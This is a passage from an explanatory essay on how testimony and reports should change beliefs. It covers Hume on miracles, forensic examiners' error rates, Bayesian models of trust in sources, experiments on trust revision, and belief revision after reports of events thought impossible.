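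Millican proposes a revised maxim, under which testimony can make an improbable event more likely than not only if the event is more probable than a false report of that very event would be, given that it did not happen. In the notation above, f must be less than p. This follows from the inequality whenever the prior p is smaller than the chance that the source would fail to report a real case. Meeting the condition isn't always enough, because a source with a low hit rate needs a still lower false-report rate.

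The revised maxim doesn't justify dismissing every miracle report in advance, because applying it requires knowing how often people falsely report that kind of event. This is a question for psychology and history. Hume takes it up in the second half of his essay, where he describes people's love of wonder, the temptation to lie for a holy cause and the many miracle stories later exposed as false. Earman's 1993 article shows how such facts could support him. If a miracle has a prior of one in 100 million, and a believer who saw it would certainly report it, then the chance of such a person reporting it falsely must be below one in 100 million for the report to outweigh the prior. Hume's readers may well doubt that any religious enthusiast is that reliable. Earman replies that probability theory doesn't fix the rate of false reports, and that some witnesses may be much more careful than others.

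People can also disagree about what the prior should be. Millican points out that a Christian can agree that the dead ordinarily stay dead and still believe that God made one exception, so counting the people who have not risen doesn't settle the Christian's disagreement with Hume. Millican thinks it is reasonable to reject miracle reports, but his reason is the lack of good evidence for supernatural intervention anywhere, not the evidence for the particular law of nature that a miracle would break.

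Hume's critics have long answered that enough independent witnesses could overcome even a tiny prior, as the three clerks did. The arithmetic is correct, but Millican objects that the hearer must know that the witnesses are independent. When they belong to the same religious movement, she has reason to suspect collusion or a shared delusion. Ahmed (2015), in *Hume and the Independent Witnesses*, argues that even witnesses who have not colluded lack the kind of independence needed to defeat Hume's argument. A convincing illusion, for example, could fool a whole crowd without any collusion, just as the misprinted notice fooled all the clerks.

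### Estimating error rates in practice

Forensic scientists measure error rates with *black-box studies*. They give examiners pairs of samples, some from the same source and some from different sources, and count how often the examiners err. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, tested 156 fingerprint examiners on pairs that came from searches of an FBI database. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, count 2,830 responses to pairs from the same finger and 11,394 to pairs from different people. The examiners declared a match in 62.6% of responses to same-finger pairs and 0.2% of responses to pairs from different people.

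The likelihood ratio of a declared match is about 313. If other evidence puts the probability that the suspect left the print at 0.5, a match raises it to about 0.997. If the prior probability is 0.001, a match raises it to only about 0.24.

One participant made most of the false matches, so that person's false-report rate was much higher than the 0.2% average and the typical examiner's was lower. No two examiners made the same false match, which suggests that a second examiner could catch many of these errors. But other examiners repeated 15% of the erroneous exclusions, in which an examiner wrongly decides that two prints come from different people. The false-report rate depends on which responses researchers count. The examiners called about 30% of the different-source pairs inconclusive or unusable, and leaving those out raises the rate from 0.2% to about 0.3%.

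Even official accounts can confuse a false-report rate with the share of reports that are wrong. A 2011 FBI study found a false-report rate of 0.1%. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, says this means examiners were wrong only once in every 1,000 times they declared a match. But the rate is a share of the pairs from different sources, not of the declared matches. In the 2025 study, the false-report rate was 0.2%, but about 1.3% of the declared matches were wrong, because the researchers included four times as many different-source pairs as same-source ones.

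In one study described by CSAFE (2025), a forensic science center based at Iowa State University, fingerprint examiners made no false matches, though they wrongly decided that 41% of the test prints had no match in the database. If a source makes no errors in n independent trials, a standard statistical rule puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate at about 3/n. A thousand trials without an error are therefore compatible with an error rate of 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without an error.

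Studies of firearms examiners, who judge whether a particular gun fired a bullet or cartridge case, have further gaps. *The Neglected Error* (2024) discusses 28 validity studies. About 35% of them reported no error rates or found no errors, and another 20% did not separate false positives from false negatives, so these studies can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio. Examiners also answered "inconclusive" far more often in the studies than they do in real cases. If in real cases they give definite answers on hard comparisons they would have called inconclusive in a study, the published error rates may be too low.

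Biedermann adds that even a well-measured rate describes a group of tests, so someone still has to judge whether the present case is similar enough to them. A blurred print from a crime scene, for example, may be much harder than the average test print. He accepts such rates as a starting point for an estimate, but not as the estimate itself.

### When rounding to zero is harmless

An agent who rounds a small false-report rate to zero gives the content a probability of 1. The probability she ignores by doing so is one minus the correct posterior. When this is small, it is approximately

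f × (1 − p) / (h × p).

Whether it matters that the posterior is rounded up to certainty depends on how small the source's false-report rate is compared with the prior. Suppose a laboratory has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-report rate of one in a million. If a patient's prior probability of having the condition was 0.05, a positive report leaves about a 1 in 47,000 chance that he doesn't have it, which the doctor can ignore for most purposes. If his prior was one in a million, the correct posterior is only 0.47, and rounding it up would mean treating as certain a report that is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

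When a reported claim can safely be rounded up to certainty, the rounding is also safe for connected beliefs. If the report bears on the patient's symptom only through the condition, rounding changes the doctor's probability for the symptom by at most the probability she ignored that the report is false.

Rounding a laboratory's small error rate down to zero can greatly distort the conclusion drawn from DNA evidence. An expert may say that only one person in a billion would match a sample by chance. Biedermann, using a formula from earlier forensic work, shows that the laboratory's own false positive rate can matter much more than this figure. If the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in a thousand comparisons of profiles that differ, the likelihood ratio is about 1,000, not a billion. For a suspect with a prior of one in a million, the probability that the sample is his is then about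 0.001, compared with 0.999 if laboratory error is ignored.

A doctor who can ignore a 1 in 47,000 chance of error when prescribing a mild drug may also not want to ignore it if the treatment would kill a healthy patient. She should be wary of rounding her probability to 1 if she expects further evidence about the condition, because conditioning on that evidence could not lower it. Small errors also add up. If someone accepts a thousand independent reports, each with a 0.001 chance of being false, and rounds each chance to zero, they will be certain that all the reports are true, even though the probability of that is about 0.37.

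## Should an improbable report lower trust in its source?

The calculations above take the source's error rates as given. Often the listener doesn't know them, and what the source says may change her estimate. Merdes and colleagues imagine that Anna, who believes vaccinating children doesn't cause autism, sees a distant acquaintance claim on social media that it does. If she thought the acquaintance highly reliable, she should now find the claim more likely. But it also seems reasonable for her to trust the acquaintance less.

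### Reliable or guessing

Bovens and Hartmann's book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) gives a simple model in which a report changes both the listener's belief in its content and her trust in the source. The source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and says "yes" with a fixed probability a, regardless of the truth. The listener doesn't know which. Let p be her prior for the content and r her *trust*, meaning her probability that the source is reliable. Before the report, she treats the content's truth and the source's reliability as independent.

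Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 0.1 probability that her patient has condition X. She sends a sample to an unfamiliar laboratory, which she thinks has a 0.9 probability of being reliable. She thinks an unreliable laboratory would report X half the time. The laboratory reports X.

| Possibility | Before | Chance of the report | Before × chance | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, reliable laboratory | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
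| X, unreliable laboratory | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| No X, reliable laboratory | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No X, unreliable laboratory | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.32 |

The fourth column adds up to 0.14, and dividing each entry by that total gives the last column. Her probability for X is the sum of the first two rows, about 0.68. Her trust is the sum of the first and third, about 0.64. In general,

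P(X | R) = p(r + a(1 − r)) / (pr + a(1 − r))

P(reliable | R) = pr / (pr + a(1 − r)).

The first formula is Bayes' rule with a hit rate of r + a(1 − r) and a false-report rate of a(1 − r), which are 0.95 and 0.05 here. The model adds the second formula.

Trust falls exactly when p is less than a, as long as r is strictly between 0 and 1. A reliable source says "yes" only if the content is true, so the doctor expects a "yes" from it with probability p. She expects one from an unreliable source with probability a. If p is less than a, a "yes" is more likely from an unreliable source, so hearing one should lower her trust.

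An improbable report therefore doesn't always count against its source. The newspaper and the clerk both report that lottery ticket 267 won. If an unreliable newspaper would print any of the 10,000 numbers at random, a is 0.0001, the same as the prior, and the reader's trust should not change. The clerk, however, only answers yes or no. If an unreliable clerk would answer by flipping a coin, a is 0.5, and a ticket holder who trusted him to degree 0.98 should trust him only to degree 0.01 after he says yes.

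If r is 1, the term a(1 − r) disappears and both formulas give 1. The report becomes hard evidence for its content, and trust stays at 1 however improbable the content was. If trust in the same clerk had started at 0.999, his "yes" would have cut it to about 0.17 and raised the probability of a win to only about 0.17.

When trust is partial, the hit rate also matters, whereas it cancels out for a fully reliable source. If even a reliable laboratory would detect only one case of X in ten, the doctor's probability for X rises only to 0.24, and her trust falls to 0.15, because a reliable laboratory would hardly ever have sent such a letter. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, show that this sensitivity is characteristic of incomplete trust. They start with conditions that together amount to Bayesian updating on a source's stated error rates. One condition is that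 only the ratios between the probabilities of the report matter, not their size. An agent who meets every condition except that one must be updating on a weighted mixture of the stated rates and some alternative account of the source. Noor and Yang give the example of an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, which is so unlikely to be genuine that the recipient suspects a scam. They also cite an experiment in which making a signal rarer without changing the ratios shifted people's average beliefs.

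### When other sources agree

Now suppose the doctor sends samples to more laboratories, which she trusts equally and considers independent, and each of them reports X.

| Laboratories reporting X | Probability of X | Trust in the first laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| One | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Two | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Three | 0.999 | 0.95 |

Her trust in the first laboratory recovers although she has heard nothing more from it. The other laboratories' reports make X probable, so the first letter no longer looks like a guess.

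Several witnesses can make an odd story more credible than a plain one, an effect that *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's book, calls "too odd not to be true." For example, a plain story might have a prior of 0.5 and an odd one a prior of 0.01. If an unreliable witness would tell each story with a probability equal to its prior, and the listener gives each witness a 0.5 probability of being reliable, one witness raises the probability of the plain story to 0.75 and that of the odd one to about 0.51. Two independent witnesses raise them to 0.90 and 0.99, because two people who were guessing would rarely tell the same odd story.

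### Two reports from the same source

Suppose instead that the first laboratory retests the patient and reports that he does not have X. A reliable laboratory would not contradict itself, so the doctor can be sure this one is unreliable, and her probability for X should return to 0.1.

She gets this answer if she carries forward all four rows of the table. If she keeps only the two totals, 0.68 and 0.64, and treats them as independent, she gets a probability of 0.31 for X. If the same two reports had arrived in the opposite order, this shortcut would have given 0.16. The shortcut fails because the two questions are not independent after the first report. If the patient does not have X, the laboratory must be unreliable.

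Merdes and colleagues call the full method *global* and the shortcut *local*. They accept that only the global method is correct, but think real agents can hardly avoid the local one. Their reason is that nobody can foresee every report a source might make, so using the global method would mean remembering all past reports and recalculating after each new one. This seems too pessimistic for one source and one question, because the four joint probabilities already contain everything relevant and the doctor can forget the letters. But with many sources reporting on many questions, the number of joint probabilities soon becomes unmanageable.

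### Sources that tend to be wrong

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the worst a source can do is guess, so a source's "yes" can never make the claim less probable. But some sources do worse than guess, and Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) point out in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that someone who hears a claim from a person she believes is a liar will consider the opposite more likely.

The philosopher Erik Olsson's 2011 model allows for this. A source's reliability is the probability, x, that it gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question, and it can be anything from 0 (always wrong) to 1. The agent spreads her belief over all these values. If m is the average, a "yes" changes her probability for the content from p to

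mp / (mp + (1 − m)(1 − p)).

She also reweights every value of x according to how well it predicted the report. If v is the variance of her distribution, which measures how unsure she is about the source, her average trust changes by

(2p − 1)v / (mp + (1 − m)(1 − p)).

Trust therefore falls whenever p is below 0.5, so the model suits the clerk but not the newspaper. How far it falls depends on how much she already knows about the source. Suppose m is 2/3, p is 0.1, and she has almost no experience of the source. With a suitable starting distribution, trust drops from 0.67 to 0.55, while her probability for the content rises to 0.18. If she had based the same average on about 300 reports checked against the facts, trust would fall by less than 0.002. This is why one surprising result hardly affects confidence in a well-validated medical test.

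If m is below 0.5, a "yes" lowers her probability for the content. But an agent can seldom discover from reports alone that a source tends to be wrong. Suppose a source answers the same question thousands of times and says "yes" two times out of three. The content may be true and the source right two-thirds of the time, or the content may be false and the source wrong two-thirds of the time. The reports are equally likely in both cases, so the agent can only choose between them using her initial beliefs. If she started at 0.5 for the content with the distribution used above, she will settle at about 0.67, even if she updates globally and however many reports she hears. Merdes and colleagues note more generally that initial trust, unlike a prior for the content, does not "wash out" as evidence accumulates.

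### What simulations found

Merdes and colleagues tested how well local versions of both models work. A simulated source made ten reports on a hypothesis, each with the same probability of being correct. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of 21 such probabilities, from 0 to 1, and 21 *base rates* (how often the hypothesis was true). They compared an agent using each model with a fixed-trust agent, which always assumed the source was right about two-thirds of the time, and an ideal agent, which knew the source's true accuracy. They scored each agent's final belief with the Brier score.

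When the agents began with a belief of 0.5, the two that revised their trust scored nearly the same as each other and much the same as the fixed-trust agent. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) had already compared strategies for judging the quality of evidence. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) notes that in those runs Olsson's agent did slightly worse than the fixed-trust agent when sources were good.

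Only the ideal agent could cope with a source that was usually wrong. The others started out mildly trusting the source, so they believed its false reports and then mistook its consistency for reliability. Starting from complete neutrality (m = 0.5) wouldn't help Olsson's agent, because the reports then wouldn't change its belief at all.

Giving the agents the true base rate helped Olsson's agent with some sources that were usually wrong. But when the base rate was close to 0 or 1, Olsson's agent relied so heavily on it that it almost ignored the reports, and it did worse than the fixed-trust agent when sources were very reliable.

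Von Sydow and colleagues then simulated networks of 50 agents for 50 rounds, with a hypothesis that was always true. Each agent sometimes received evidence directly, and could share its opinion with others once it was confident enough. Agents that revised their trust using Olsson's model learned faster at first than agents with fixed trust. The fixed-trust agents later caught up, and overtook them when the evidence was right only 66% of the time. In some runs the trust-revising agents split permanently into opposed camps, even though they had no motive to favor a side, because each camp came to treat the other's reports as evidence for its own view. A fixed-trust agent working alone learned slowly, but given long enough it was bound to reach the truth if its evidence was right more often than not.

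### How people revise their trust

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people judge sources by what they say. Participants read short scenarios. In one, either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict recommended a cough remedy that was either expected (plenty to drink) or unexpected (valium). Each participant saw only one combination of source and claim type. Some rated how convincing the claim was, before and after learning who made it. Others rated the source's reliability, before and after learning the claim. All ratings ran from 0 to 10.

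| Estimated average change | First study | Repeat with a new sample |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim, reliable source | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Belief in the claim, unreliable source | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Reliability of the source, expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Reliability of the source, unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

In the first study, 99 people rated claims and 131 rated sources. The repeat had 79 people in each group. Its result for unexpected claims was inconclusive, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.22, so the evidence that expected claims raise trust is more consistent than the evidence that unexpected ones lower it.

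In a third experiment, with 416 people, nobody had to rate a source. Participants read one claim by a person and then rated a second, neutral claim by the same person. They rated the second claim 0.64 points higher if the first had been expected than if it had been unexpected. Neither group differed decisively from people who had read only the second claim. People therefore seem to revise their trust without prompting, but the experiment doesn't show whether good or bad first impressions matter more.

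Collins and colleagues take the drop in belief after an unreliable source's claim as support for Olsson's model, since a source who is only guessing should leave belief unchanged. But participants first rated each claim without knowing who had made it, and they may have assumed an ordinary, fairly trustworthy speaker. Learning that the speaker was a drug addict would then lower their ratings even if they thought his word was uninformative rather than evidence against the claim.

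In Bovens and Hartmann's example, the prior is 0.3, trust starts at 0.5 and a is 0.9. One report lowers trust to 0.25, and further reports from other sources raise it again. In *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018) tested whether people's trust also falls and then recovers as more sources agree. They asked 100 people how likely a UK stock market crash was within six months, and how reliable economists are at predicting one. Three economists then said, one after another, that they were completely certain of a crash. In a second scenario, three biologists predicted growth in Norway's salmon population, which participants already thought likely.

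Participants gave the crash an average probability of 0.29, though they had just read that the historical rate was 5%. Trust in the first economist dropped after his prediction and rose as the others agreed, while trust in the biologists stayed roughly level, going from 0.73 to 0.78. After three predictions, belief in the crash was 0.65. It fell to 0.32 when participants learned that all the economists had trained at the same bad school, and to 0.55 when they learned that the shared school was a good one.

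Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, found the same dip and recovery in two further experiments with 100 people each. They reported Bayes factors, which are how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. The factor for the dip was about 10,900 in the first experiment and about 350 in the second, and the factors for the recovery were larger. In the second experiment, some participants learned that the economists had all attended one school of unknown quality, and their belief in the crash and their trust both fell. Neither fell among participants who learned that the economists had attended different schools.

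These results go in the direction the model predicts but don't test its numbers. The researchers never asked participants how often an unreliable economist would predict a crash, and the model predicts a dip in trust only if that figure is higher than their prior probability of a crash. The 2018 paper acknowledges that it did not measure this and that it used only two scenarios.

### Does this entrench error?

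If people judge sources by what they already believe, those who start out wrong may come to distrust the sources that could correct them. Suppose two doctors both trust a laboratory to degree 0.9, with a = 0.5, but one gives X a prior of 0.9 and the other 0.1. After the laboratory reports X, the first doctor's trust rises to 0.94 and the second's falls to 0.64. Noor and Yang show that Bayesian updating itself produces a form of confirmation bias in this way.

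*Interpretive Blindness* (Asher and Hunter, 2021) argues that updating trust in a source on its own reports can make learning impossible. The paper describes a learner who gets all his information from one outlet and initially gives it a 0.6 probability of being trustworthy. He expects each new installment of its coverage with probability 0.8 if the outlet is trustworthy and 0.2 if it is not. Each installment therefore multiplies the odds in the outlet's favor by four, and his trust rises from 0.6 to 0.86, 0.96 and 0.99. He also assumes that the outlet's coverage is complete, so the more he trusts it, the less he believes anything it leaves out. Eventually he gives no weight to evidence from elsewhere.

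Asher and Hunter argue that some outlets are *argumentatively complete*, meaning that they have a reply to any criticism, including criticism based on general standards for judging sources, such as a record of accurate predictions. They model an attempt to get the learner to stop relying on such an outlet as a game. A persuader proposes reasons to trust a rival source, and the learner accepts a proposal only if he has no argument against it. Since his outlet will always supply an argument, the persuader has no winning strategy.

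Part of this entrenchment comes from counting the same evidence more than once. Asher and Hunter say that trust can grow even if the outlet only repeats itself. But once the learner has heard a story, he should expect to hear it again whether or not the outlet is trustworthy. The repetition therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and a learner who conditions correctly would not trust the outlet more because of it.

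Neither of the two doctors, by contrast, has miscalculated. Their trust diverged, but their beliefs moved closer together, with the first doctor's probability for X rising from 0.9 to 0.99 and the second's from 0.1 to 0.68. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, reports from independent sources can overcome any prior above zero. Suppose someone gives a claim a probability of 0.001, trusts each source to degree 0.6, and thinks an unreliable source would assert the claim half the time. The first report reduces her trust in its source to 0.003. But each report multiplies the odds of the claim by four, so after five reports she thinks it slightly more likely than not. After ten, she is almost certain of it and trusts the first source more than she did at the start.

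This remedy fails if she thinks the sources are all repeating the same script, like the clerks misled by one notice. Ten such reports raise the claim's probability only from 0.001 to 0.004. A learner is in the same position if his favorite outlet persuades him that all its rivals are colluding. The result is worse in Olsson's model, where the rivals' reports push him further from the truth once his average trust in them falls below 0.5.

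Asher and Hunter think the weak point is the rule that lets any counterargument block a proposal. They suggest that the learner should discount attacks on rival sources from an outlet that presents itself as complete and trustworthy and attacks every other view. If he does, the persuader has a winning strategy, provided she reaches him before the outlet has closed his mind. In their example, two sources conflict, and the learner gives probability 0.6 to the hypothesis that one is trustworthy and 0.4 to the hypothesis that the other is. He continues to learn from both.

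The most direct remedy is to check sources against outcomes, not against beliefs. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann compare this strategy with others, treating calibration as one way to gain confidence in an instrument. If the doctor in the first example later learns for certain that her patient has X, her trust in the laboratory should rise to 0.95, above where it began. If she learns that he does not, it should drop to zero. Von Sydow and colleagues caution that even outcomes involve some interpretation, since people infer a pregnancy from a growing belly or later a baby. They still consider the distinction useful in practice, though people often cannot find out whether what they hear from others is true.

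## What if the agent had ruled out what the source reports?

Suppose the doctor is certain that her patient does not have condition X, because she believes that only people with a particular gene can get it and that he lacks the gene. Her prior for X is exactly zero. The laboratory then reports that he has X.

If she thinks the laboratory could ever report X falsely, she can still apply Bayes' rule. Her prior for X is zero, so her posterior is also zero, and she concludes that the laboratory has made a mistake. No number of further reports of X from fallible laboratories would change her mind.

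If she takes the false-report rate to be zero, the formula divides zero by zero. She was sure that the patient did not have X and that the laboratory would not report X unless he did, so she had ruled out the letter she is now holding. At least one of her certainties must be wrong, but she can't work out which from her probabilities. She can't condition on the report's content either, because P(X) is zero. Halpern (2018) notes in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* that this problem is important in game theory, where a player's strategy may depend on what others would believe if she made a move they were sure she wouldn't make.

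### Never assigning zero

The simplest remedy is to give probability zero only to contradictions. Philosophers call probabilities that follow this rule *regular*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), for example, suggests giving "the Pope is a Hindu" a probability of 0.00001 instead of zero. If the doctor also gives X a small positive probability, a report of X from a fully reliable laboratory raises the probability of X to 1 and that of the symptom, Y, to 0.8, as it did when her prior for X was 0.05.

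However, as Hájek (2003) points out in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, the rule conflicts with conditioning. Once the doctor conditions on X, she gives its negation probability zero. Her probabilities are then no longer regular, so the rule protects her only until she first treats something as certain.

Giving every possibility a positive probability is also difficult when there are infinitely many possibilities. Imagine a lottery with infinitely many tickets, all equally likely to win. If each ticket had a probability of one in a million, two million of them would have a total probability of 2, and any other positive real number would also push the total above 1. Probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would add up to 1, but they would favor some tickets over others for no reason.

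Even unequal probabilities can't solve the problem for a quantity that can take any value on a continuous scale, such as a patient's exact temperature. At most ten mutually exclusive possibilities can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most 100 can have 1/100 or more, and so on. The possibilities with positive probability can therefore be put in a numbered list, but a continuous scale has too many values to list this way. Hájek proves that every assignment of probabilities over a set this large leaves uncountably many genuine possibilities with a probability that is zero, infinitesimal or vague, or with no probability at all.

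An *infinitesimal* is a number greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. In number systems that include infinitesimals, such as the *hyperreals*, every ticket in the infinite lottery can have the same positive probability. *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025) counts it as an advantage that an agent can then condition on any ticket's winning. A fully reliable source can raise an infinitesimal prior to 1, but if the source's false-report rate is any positive real number, the posterior remains infinitesimal.

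Timothy Williamson raised another objection to infinitesimal probabilities in 2007, arguing that they give different probabilities to events of exactly the same kind. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever. The probability that every toss lands heads is half the probability that every toss after the first does, since the first must land heads as well. Yet both events are endless runs of heads from a fair coin, so Williamson held that they should be equally probable. Their shared probability would then equal half of itself, so it would have to be zero rather than infinitesimal.

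*Regularity and hyperreal credences* (2014) objects that hyperreals make finer distinctions than people's degrees of belief do, though they may be useful in building models. Other critics argue that for any number system, some set of possibilities is too large for every member to have a positive probability. Hofweber (2018), in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures*, replies that this argument misunderstands the role of numbers in measuring probability, and that hyperreal values can give every possibility a positive probability in a set of any size.

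### Fallback distributions

The doctor might have ruled X out and still think that if the patient did have X, he would probably have the symptom. The usual ratio definition of conditional probability can't express this view, so Hájek proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic and defining an ordinary probability as a probability conditional on something trivially true.

*Popper functions*, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, work this way. Their main axiom is a form of the multiplication rule, which here gives

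P(X and Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X).

If P(X) is positive, this equation fixes P(Y | X). If P(X) is zero, both sides are zero for any value of P(Y | X), so the doctor can set that value to 0.8 without contradicting herself. *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016) notes that such functions exist for every set of possibilities, finite or infinite.

Another way to record the same opinions is an ordered list of distributions, which Halpern calls a *lexicographic probability system*. The agent uses the first distribution until she learns something to which it gives probability zero, and then falls back on the next. More exactly, when she learns a statement, she discards every distribution that gives it probability zero, conditions each of the others on it, and keeps them in order. Here are the doctor's distributions for the four possibilities:

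| Possibility | First distribution | Fallback | After learning X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| X without Y | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Y without X | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The report of X rules out both possibilities she had taken seriously, so she discards the first distribution and uses the fallback. The fallback already gives X probability 1, so conditioning on X doesn't change it. Her probability for the symptom rises from 0.1 to 0.8.

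She would not fall back if the laboratory had reported only the symptom, because the first distribution gives Y a positive probability. Conditioning on Y would leave her probability for X at zero, even though she thinks the symptom is eight times as common in people with the condition as in people without it.

The agent can also express the list using an infinitesimal, ε, by multiplying the fallback by ε and adding it to the first distribution. This gives the two X possibilities weights of 0.8ε and 0.2ε. Conditioning on X divides both by their total, ε, and leaves 0.8 and 0.2. Halpern shows that lists and infinitesimals are equivalent for making decisions when there are finitely many possibilities, but that infinitesimals can represent more when there are infinitely many.

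So far the doctor has conditioned on the letter's content. If she conditions on its arrival instead, her fallback must also cover the possibility that the laboratory is wrong. Suppose that, given that the letter arrives, the fallback assigns 0.7 to the patient having X and 0.3 to a laboratory error. Her first distribution gave both of these zero, so she had treated the laboratory as fully reliable, yet after the letter her probability for X is only 0.7. So a false-report rate of zero is not enough to override a prior of zero. To become certain of X, she must also have placed laboratory errors further down her list than X.

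### Ordering possibilities by plausibility

Another approach drops probabilities and describes an agent who believes some statements and not others. The dominant theory of this kind is *AGM*, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes all their logical consequences. To revise her beliefs by a report, the agent first removes enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply that the report's content is false. She then adds the content and everything that follows from it together with her remaining beliefs.

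In AGM, the *success postulate* requires the agent to believe the new information after every revision. Another postulate requires her new beliefs to be consistent unless the information is itself a contradiction. Unlike conditioning, revision therefore gives a usable result even when she had firmly believed the opposite. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, explain that the theory assumes the new information is more reliable than the old beliefs, which they say is obviously not right in every situation.

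The theory is also meant to capture minimal change, the idea that the agent should keep as many of her old beliefs as possible. If the report's content is compatible with her beliefs, the postulates require her to keep them all. But if it contradicts one of them, the postulates require much less. She could respond to every such contradiction by abandoning all her old beliefs, keeping only the report's content and its logical consequences, and still satisfy the basic postulates. For example, a doctor who learned that she was wrong about X could also give up unrelated beliefs, such as her belief about her own address, without violating them.

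Adam Grove's 1988 model makes the idea of minimal change more specific. It ranks complete descriptions of the world, called *possible worlds*, by plausibility, and the agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible ones. After a report, she believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds where the report is true. Suppose the doctor ranks the possibilities, from most to least plausible, as neither X nor Y, Y without X, both X and Y, and X without Y. She first believes that the patient has neither. When the laboratory reports X, she moves to the most plausible world where he has X and believes that he has both. Grove proved that these revisions are exactly the ones that satisfy the six basic AGM postulates and two further postulates about combining pieces of information.

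Freund and Lehmann propose a much stronger postulate, under which any two sets of beliefs that rule out a report's content must become identical once they are revised to include it. Suppose two doctors both believe the patient does not have X, but one thinks he is left-handed and the other thinks he is right-handed. When both learn that he has X, the postulate requires at least one of them to give up her belief about his handedness. Freund and Lehmann admit that the postulate seems wrong at first sight. They defend it as the right addition to AGM, but also suggest that AGM is the wrong framework for studying repeated revisions.

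An ordering also leaves out how much more plausible one world is than another. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's *ranking theory* adds this by giving each world a whole number that measures how firmly the agent disbelieves it. At least one world has rank 0, and a statement's rank is the lowest rank of any world where it is true. Suppose the doctor's four worlds, in the order above, have ranks 0, 1, 3 and 4. The rank of X is then 3. If she becomes certain of X, she removes the worlds without X and subtracts 3 from the ranks of the others, so X with Y gets rank 0 and X without Y gets rank 1. She now believes only to degree 1 that the patient has the symptom. Ranks behave much like exponents of an infinitesimal ε, so a rank of 3 corresponds to a probability of roughly ε³.

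### Hard and soft information

*Dynamic epistemic logic* studies how events such as announcements change what people know and believe. In its simplest form, a fully trusted announcement deletes every world in which the announced statement is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) explains why this method fails when the announcement contradicts a belief. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds she considers possible. An announcement that contradicts one of her beliefs is false in all of those worlds, so it deletes them all. There is then no world left in which any statement is false, so she believes every statement, including contradictions.

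A plausibility ordering solves this problem, because the agent can move to the most plausible of the remaining worlds. It also lets her respond to a report without removing any worlds. In *Dynamic logic for belief revision*, van Benthem (2004) calls information *hard* if it removes worlds and *soft* if it only changes their order. A card player who sees someone play the ace of spades knows that nobody still holds it. If she sees an opponent smile, she may find it more plausible that he holds a trump card, but she doesn't rule out that he has none.

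Van Benthem describes two ways to reorder worlds. A *lexicographic upgrade* moves every world where the report is true above every world where it is false, and otherwise keeps the old order. An *elite change* moves only the most plausible worlds where the report is true to the top. The table shows how a report of X changes the doctor's order under each policy, and how it changes the order if she treats the report as hard information.

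| Plausibility | Before | Hard information | Lexicographic upgrade | Elite change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Neither | X and Y | X and Y | X and Y |
| Second | Y without X | X without Y | X without Y | Neither |
| Third | X and Y | Deleted | Neither | Y without X |
| Lowest | X without Y | Deleted | Y without X | X without Y |

In all three cases she believes that the patient has both the condition and the symptom. If she then finds that he doesn't have the symptom, she will still believe he has the condition if she used a lexicographic upgrade, but not if she used an elite change.

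She can undo only the soft changes. If she deletes the worlds without X, she can't get them back if the laboratory withdraws its report. After a lexicographic upgrade, those worlds are still in her ordering, and a second upgrade by "not X" would restore exactly the order she started with. Van Benthem notes that whether a change is soft may depend on how the agent responds rather than on the report, so two people could reasonably treat the same letter differently.

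Conditioning is the probabilistic counterpart of hard information. Sven Ove Hansson proposed a softer alternative in 2023, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In his proposal, an agent fully believes a statement if its probability is 1 or only infinitesimally less. When she accepts a report, she can raise the probability of its content to infinitesimally less than 1, which leaves its negation an infinitesimal probability. She uses Jeffrey's rule, which sets a statement's probability to a chosen value and leaves unchanged all probabilities conditional on the statement and on its negation. If the report is not self-contradictory, her full beliefs then change as AGM requires, and she can still reverse the change.

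The success postulate can fail even for a fully trusted report if the report is about the hearer's beliefs. Suppose someone truthfully tells the doctor, "He has X, but you don't believe it." If she accepts this, she comes to believe that he has X, which makes the second half false. This problem doesn't arise for reports of plain facts, such as the laboratory's.

### Refusing the report

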